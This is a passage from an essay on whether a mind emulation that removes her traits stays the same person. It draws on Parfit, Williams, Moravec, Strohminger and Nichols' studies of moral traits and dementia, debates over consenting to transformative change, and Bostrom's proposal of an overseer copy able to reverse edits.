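She loses 5 per cent of her remaining traits in the first year, 10 per cent in the eleventh, and half in the nineteenth. In the twentieth she loses her last trait, and the chain of continuity breaks. If she had replaced each lost trait with a new one, she would have changed by only 5 per cent a year and the chain need not have broken. Continuity is therefore easier to keep when traits are replaced than when they are only removed.

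Parfit thought that the question of which year she stopped existing may have no answer beyond the facts already given. He compared it to asking whether a club that stops meeting and starts again years later, with the same name and rules, is the same club or a new one. Someone who knew everything about the meetings would have nothing left to find out. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, and that connection comes in degrees. At the start, the woman could therefore reasonably care a great deal about what happens to her in year 2 and much less about year 18.

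The same reasoning applies to the two copies. Each is connected to the original woman as strongly as she is to herself from one day to the next. In Parfit's view, she has what matters in survival twice over, even though she can't be identical to both of them.

Bernard Williams gave a reason to resist this in 1970. Suppose someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, but will first erase your memories and change your character. Most people would not be comforted, and might be more afraid. If the emulation would fear torture in year 18 as much as torture tomorrow, she does not really believe that only a small part of her will be there to feel it. Parfit's supporters can reply that this fear may be unreliable because it evolved in creatures who never faced such edits. They then have to explain why other intuitions about identity, including those that support their own view, are more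 reliable.

Moravec expected that people would also lose their identities by adding to their minds. Minds that could exchange memories and skills would keep replacing their own with better ones, until most of what each remembered had happened to somebody else. He thought the concept of "you" would then become "fuzzy" and that larger, communal selves would replace individual ones. Such a person could pass every test of continuity from one year to the next and still end up sharing nearly all her memories and skills with her neighbours.

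### Which changes people think matter

The arithmetic counted every trait equally, but hardly anyone thinks losing a taste for coffee matters as much as losing one's conscience. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five studies on which parts of the mind people consider most important to identity.

In one study, 148 Americans read about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after an accident. Different participants read different versions, then rated how strongly they disagreed that he was still Jim, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The average was 2.3 when nothing else changed, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, and 3.7 when he lost either his memories of his life or all his desires. On average, then, people leaned slightly towards thinking that a man without desires was still himself. Only the loss of his moral conscience moved the average past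 neutral, to 4.8.

Another study tested something closer to editing an emulation. The researchers asked 209 Americans to imagine pills that each permanently removed one trait and left the rest of the mind alone. Participants rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0 per cent (the same person) to 100 per cent (completely different). The table gives some average ratings for traits that someone editing an emulation might remove.

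| Trait removed | Average rated change |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment of a favourite food | 28% |
| Enjoyment of sex | 52% |
| Anxiety | 54% |
| Ability to feel pain | 58% |
| Being a jerk | 64% |
| Empathy for the suffering of others | 64% |

Moral traits averaged 61 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for desires and preferences and 39 per cent for memories. But scores for memories varied widely, with 53 per cent for forgetting time spent with one's parents and 22 per cent for forgetting one's commute.

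These percentages are more useful for ranking edits than for measuring how much of a self each edit removes, since the figures for pain, anxiety and the enjoyment of sex add up to 164 per cent. The ranking suggests that other people would find an emulation without pain more changed than one who no longer enjoyed food.

People's judgments about how much a change alters someone don't show which edits are bad. People thought that losing empathy and ceasing to be a jerk would change someone equally, but an emulation's friends would welcome only the second. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) cite experiments in which adults described another person's "true self" as morally good, so the friends might say that the emulation had become more herself once she stopped being a jerk.

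The remaining studies gave similar results. When 318 people imagined a man's soul moving into a new body, they thought his honesty was much more likely to go with it than his hunger. Another 118 people chose which traits would survive reincarnation, and they picked every moral trait more often than any other trait, including intelligence and creativity. In another study, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years. They thought that newfound cruelty would alter the friend's true self by 71 per cent and a reduced sex drive by 38 per cent.

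### When a relative has dementia

Imaginary pills may not be a good guide to how people react when somebody they love really changes. For *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people from online support groups, mostly spouses or partners of patients with neurodegenerative diseases. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which can make people dishonest, tactless and less empathetic. Alzheimer's disease affected 114, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement.

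The relatives rated from 1 to 5 how much each patient was still the same person underneath. The average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases interfered with daily life about equally, so the difference does not simply reflect how ill the patients were.

Across all three diseases, an increase of one standard deviation in moral change was associated with an estimated increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. Language loss had a much smaller effect (0.15), and memory loss had no measurable effect.

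The finding about memory is weaker than it sounds. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimate for memory loss was 0.28, about half the 0.52 for moral change. The memory estimate was not statistically significant, but with only 114 patients the study could easily have missed a real effect.

The results for feeling are mixed too. Blunted emotions made almost no difference to whether Alzheimer's patients seemed like the same person, which might encourage an emulation who wants to remove her affect. But for frontotemporal dementia, the researchers counted apathy and reduced empathy as moral symptoms, and they left blunted emotions out of the analysis because these correlated so closely with the other symptoms. They could not tell whether a husband seemed like a stranger because he had stopped behaving well or because he had stopped feeling anything for his wife. If an emulation removed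 her affect, her family might not be able to separate loss of feeling from bad behavior either.

The same relatives rated both the moral changes and the changes in identity, so a woman who already felt that she had lost her husband may have judged his behaviour more harshly.

Even with perfect data, these studies could not establish whether someone is still the same person, and Strohminger and Nichols say they aim to describe what people think. In everyday speech, "he's not the same person" often means only that someone's character has changed. A wife who says this about her husband usually doesn't treat him as dead, and she still visits him and signs his forms as his wife.

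Moral character also isn't enough to make someone the same person, because many people share it. Two copies of a kind woman would both be kind, and so might her neighbour. Something else, such as memory or a continuous physical history, has to explain why the neighbour isn't her.

The studies may still matter for identity if Parfit is right, because he leaves open how much each kind of connection should count, and people could reasonably give more weight to the ones they care about. In their dementia study, Strohminger and Nichols found that moral change in patients was associated with worse relationships, and that the link nearly disappeared once they controlled for whether the patient still seemed the same person. This suggests that if an emulated woman removed her empathy, her marriage might suffer because her husband no longer saw her as the same person, even if she had a good philosophical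 argument that she was.

### Consenting to different values

Somebody who removes her affect also removes much of what she would use to judge the result. Chalmers would refuse to become a Vulcan, but the resulting Vulcan might see nothing to complain about, because it could not miss music or feel sorry about the change.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they can't learn without having it and changes the standards by which they judge it. She asks whether someone considering such an experience should go by their present preferences or the ones they would have afterwards. Agar adds that a person may make a choice that is wrong by their present values and later be glad of it because the choice changed those values.

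If this made consent impossible, nobody could consent to having a child. Blackford points out that people often make transformative choices, and argues that they can only go by their present values. But those values usually include some openness to change. Children look forward to being adults, although they half know they will come to care about different things. Someone who trains as a doctor has met doctors and has a rough idea of how the work will change her.

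The first person to remove her affect would have no such guide. Blackford draws on Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration, in which someone tries to become a particular kind of person, and adventure, in which she starts without knowing what she will become. He thinks radical enhancement would at first be a high-risk adventure, so he recommends small steps, with time to assess the result after each.

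Later approval is also less reassuring after removing affect than after becoming a parent. A new mother gains a love she didn't have before, and she can usually still remember and weigh what she gave up. A woman without affect knows that she used to enjoy her garden, but she can no longer feel its appeal when she asks whether the edit was worth it.

She can still give the kind of consent that allows others to carry out her wishes. Patients can consent to brain surgery that might alter their personality if they understand the risk and nobody has pressured them. But consent covers only what happens to the person who gives it. If the edits eventually produced someone else, the woman who agreed to them would have been deciding for another person, as a parent does for a child. The woman in year 18 could then rightly object that nobody had asked her.

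### A copy with the power to reverse the change

Bostrom proposed something similar to his and Shulman's idea of letting an earlier saved version review an edit in a footnote to his earlier essay on human evolution. He suggested "safety pacts" for people who worry that new abilities might unexpectedly shift their basic preferences. Before the modification, a person gives agents she trusts the power to undo it if they believe it has changed her in a way she wouldn't have approved beforehand. An emulation could appoint a copy of herself to oversee the process, with the power to reverse the changes within a set period.

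The copy has an advantage over a friend because she knows the woman's values firsthand and still has the feelings that the edit removed. If the edited woman reports that she spends her evenings calmly sorting files, the copy can tell whether that would have horrified her before the edit.

An overseer who keeps running will also change. After a year of watching, she will have memories and perhaps resentments of her own, and by Moravec's account she will be a different person. Keeping her paused until the review, as in Bostrom and Shulman's version, would prevent this.

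For a series of edits, it also matters which copy judges them. Suppose the woman who removes a trait each year makes a fresh copy before every edit. The copy who reviews the twelfth edit already lacks 11 traits and compares 9 traits with 8, so she may see little to object to. The copy from before the first edit would compare 20 traits with 8. An emulation who feared drifting by small steps should therefore keep the first copy as an overseer, even if she appoints newer ones too.

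The length of the period is a compromise, because a day may be too short for the edited woman to discover that she no longer phones her friends, but going back to the saved version after ten years would erase a decade of somebody's life. Engineers could avoid that loss only if they understood her brain well enough to restore the missing trait without changing her later memories.

Bostrom's standard also favours the values a person held before the edit. A bigoted man might appoint a bigoted copy of himself as overseer, and the copy would reverse any edit that made the man less bigoted. Blackford similarly says that our ancestors might have blocked changes we now welcome, such as the loosening of many sexual taboos, if they had foreseen them. The pact would be fairer if the overseer had to hear the edited person's reasons before deciding, though she could still reject good reasons because she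 didn't yet share the values behind them.

The overseer, who is the woman's copy, is also a person on all four accounts, with the same memories and love for the same husband. If she approves the edit, she will have no further task, and somebody will have to decide whether she goes on running and who pays for it. She might veto a good edit because she expects to be deleted if she approves it. The woman should therefore promise, before either of them changes, that her copy can go on living whatever the copy decides.
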